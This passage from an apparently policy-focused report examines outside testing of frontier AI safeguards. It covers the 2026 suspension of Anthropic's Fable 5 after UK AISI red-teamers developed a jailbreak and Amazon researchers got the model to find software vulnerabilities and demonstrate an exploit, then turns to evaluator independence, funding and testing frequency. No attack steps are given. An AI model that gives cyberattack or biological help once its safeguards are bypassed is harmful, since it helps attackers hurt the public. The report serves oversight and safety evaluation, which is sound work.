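| SecureBio under Anthropic's new tiers | Narrow, with approval needed to publish | Review of one chapter of a risk report |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The regulator can demand access, and signatories use outside evaluators | Testing expected, with the method largely left to developers |
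| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Published documents and incident reports | Paperwork only |

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Outside testing can reveal a problem even when no one has agreed what should happen next, as Anthropic learned in a June 2026 dispute about cyber safeguards.

On 9 June, the day Anthropic released Fable 5, Xander Davies, who leads red-teaming at UK AISI, wrote that his colleagues had developed a jailbreak within a few hours and extended it over two more days of testing. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the institute described this as "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak. Three days after the release, Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that no tester had yet found a universal jailbreak. Both statements can be true, but they give different impressions of how well the safeguards held up.

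On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality right away, so it switched both models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known US use of export-control powers of this kind.

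Anthropic said the letter gave no specific reasons and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. It later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers who had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to demonstrate an exploit. When Anthropic gave weaker models the same tasks, many found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could demonstrate the exploit.

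On 26 June, the department allowed Mythos 5 to go to "certain trusted partners" in a letter that did not mention Fable (Fortune, 2026). It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed on X (Bove, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). Fable returned the next day, after an 18-day suspension, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but caused more false alarms for programmers. Anthropic also says that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

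UK AISI, the US government and several private organisations tested the safeguards before launch, and Amazon tested them afterwards. But there were no rules for how serious a flaw had to be before a model was withdrawn, who should judge the evidence, or how the company could respond. The remedy was also poorly matched to the problem, because an American could have used the same technique as a foreigner. However, the order did get the flaw fixed within three weeks, which a tester without legal power could not have counted on.

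A dispute about biological uplift would be harder to settle. Anthropic could rerun the Amazon tasks on other models within days, but laboratory tests of uplift all take longer.

Anthropic has since proposed scoring a jailbreak on four points: how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it unlocks, how much work is needed to turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. Anthropic is drafting this scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others for use on cyberattacks. A biological version would need different evidence for the first and third points, because turning an answer into a biological attack also takes materials and laboratory skill. A score also has no effect until someone decides what response it should trigger. Anthropic wants a transparent and fair statutory process, grounded in technical facts, for blocking unsafe models. A law could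 add a deadline for written reasons and a quick appeal, neither of which existed on 12 June.

### Evaluators who depend on the companies they judge

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic pays for the work directly. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic and Accenture have also run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they evaluate. A firm with such business could lose much more than its evaluation fee if it wrote a harsh report on biological safeguards.

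Declining payment removes only some of the pressure on evaluators. A company that dislikes a report can exclude its author from the next round of testing, and an organisation that exists to test frontier models can do little work without access to them. Reuters has seen a contract that bars evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Company employees may also hesitate to help evaluators. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes.

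Tech Policy Press published the most direct remedy for evaluators' financial dependence on the companies they evaluate. Frontier companies would pay into a common fund that pays the evaluators, so no evaluator would rely on a single client. The proposal has the Frontier Model Forum start the fund, which would leave the industry's own body involved with the money. It would be safer for a regulator to collect the payments and assign an evaluator to each model, because companies would then also be unable to choose their own evaluators.

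Evaluators need publication rights as well as money. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and disclosure of redactions and limits on access. Such disclosure would burden a company very little. If an evaluator can at least write "we asked to see the vetting records and the company refused", readers know which claim remains unchecked.

### The UK's AI Biosecurity Lab

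Public institutions can also depend on AI companies. On 24 October 2026, the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, an independent non-profit with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) lists its first tasks as detecting biological threats earlier and developing vaccines and treatments faster. Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research, a British company that builds AI models for biology, will be research partners.

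The companies' share is computing, credits for their models, special access and technical support. Stan (2026) points out in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* that the announcement named no director, site or start date, and that none of the companies' share is cash. Up to two-thirds of the headline £300 million can therefore be spent only on what two suppliers provide. If the lab builds an outbreak-detection system around Claude or GPT-Rosalind, changing supplier later will be expensive.

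This is a reasonable arrangement for a defence laboratory, because it gets access to strong models that it might otherwise struggle to afford, and nobody has asked it to audit OpenAI or Anthropic. The danger is that ministers or the public come to treat the laboratory as a check on its donors. Its scientists will probably learn a lot about how these models handle difficult biology, including where the safeguards fail, but they would be reporting on companies that supply most of their resources.

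The best protection is to have a body other than the lab do the audit work. The same package of measures includes £120 million for the AI Security Institute. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) describes the institute as the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates cutting-edge models. The lab could pass any safeguard failure it finds to the institute under a written rule, so that its scientists would not have to consider whether each report might put the next year's credits at risk.

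### Short tests of systems that keep changing

SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 by hand for 22 hours, compared with the more than 1,700 hours that people spent attacking Anthropic's latest classifiers. A short test can prove that a weakness exists, as when UK AISI found one on Fable 5 within hours, but passing a short test is weak evidence that safeguards are strong.

Even a longer test would only show how the safeguards performed at the time of testing. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* stresses that a model can answer the same input differently from one run to the next. Companies also change their classifiers between model launches, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.

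Suppose a company makes a change every week and one accidentally opens a gap in its safeguards. If outsiders test twice a year, the gap will last about three months on average before the next test. With monthly tests, it will last about two weeks. Nobody could repeat a full expert red-team every month, but a fixed set of biological prompts is easy to run that often. It therefore makes sense to run frequent automated tests on the live product, and a full expert test before each major launch and whenever the company loosens a safeguard. The company would have to announce such changes to evaluators, because they wouldn't otherwise know when to return.

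### Secret and hazardous findings

An evaluator of biological risk handles some details that would help an attacker and others that would help a competitor. This is difficult because, as a person with experience of such disputes told Reuters, information a company regards as valuable intellectual property can also show how risky its model is.

An essay by the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which UK AISI summarises, recommends dividing hazardous details into public and withheld information in much the same way as the Frontier Model Forum's reporting tiers. SecureBio also has a rule that when it removes something, it says whether the omission materially affects its conclusions, so readers know whether the published part of a report can support them.

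Evaluators need tighter security to protect companies' trade secrets. METR (2026) reports that its researchers can view transcripts only from models they have permission to study, and that most of its services accept logins only from approved devices. Such measures weaken a company's case for blocking access altogether. A small biology group may find them hard to afford, so a common fund could also help pay for them.

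### Too few qualified people

Biological red-teaming needs people who understand dangerous pathogens and also know how to attack an AI model. The EU Code exempts developers who cannot find a qualified evaluator, which suggests that its drafters expected a shortage. To protect trade secrets, companies have considered barring anyone embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. This would worsen the shortage, and with only a handful of specialists, some developers would have no evaluator. A fixed waiting period on particular secrets would protect companies while reducing the supply of evaluators less.

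Specialists could also spend less time on routine testing if they wrote and maintained standard biological tests that staff with less training could run. They could then concentrate on new attacks and ambiguous answers. France's AI evaluation institute, in another piece that UK AISI summarises, advises evaluators with limited time to ask first which decision a test could change. By that standard, trying to break safeguards that a company is about to relax is worth more than measuring a model's virology knowledge again.

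### Open-weight models abroad

Open-weight models are in one way easier to verify than closed ones. Anyone can confirm that they have the same version as other users, and can test it for months without needing permission or having their findings edited. But if the tests find a problem, the developer can't change the copies already in use, and audit laws in California or Europe have little power over a developer that does no business there.

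Testing has to come before release, and the developer has to want it. NTI's working group is a modest start because it includes Chinese evaluators. A developer in Beijing may take a warning more seriously if it comes from a Chinese laboratory that used a shared method than if it comes from Washington. If the developer releases the model anyway, DNA suppliers and health agencies can still use the test result to learn what would-be attackers can now do.
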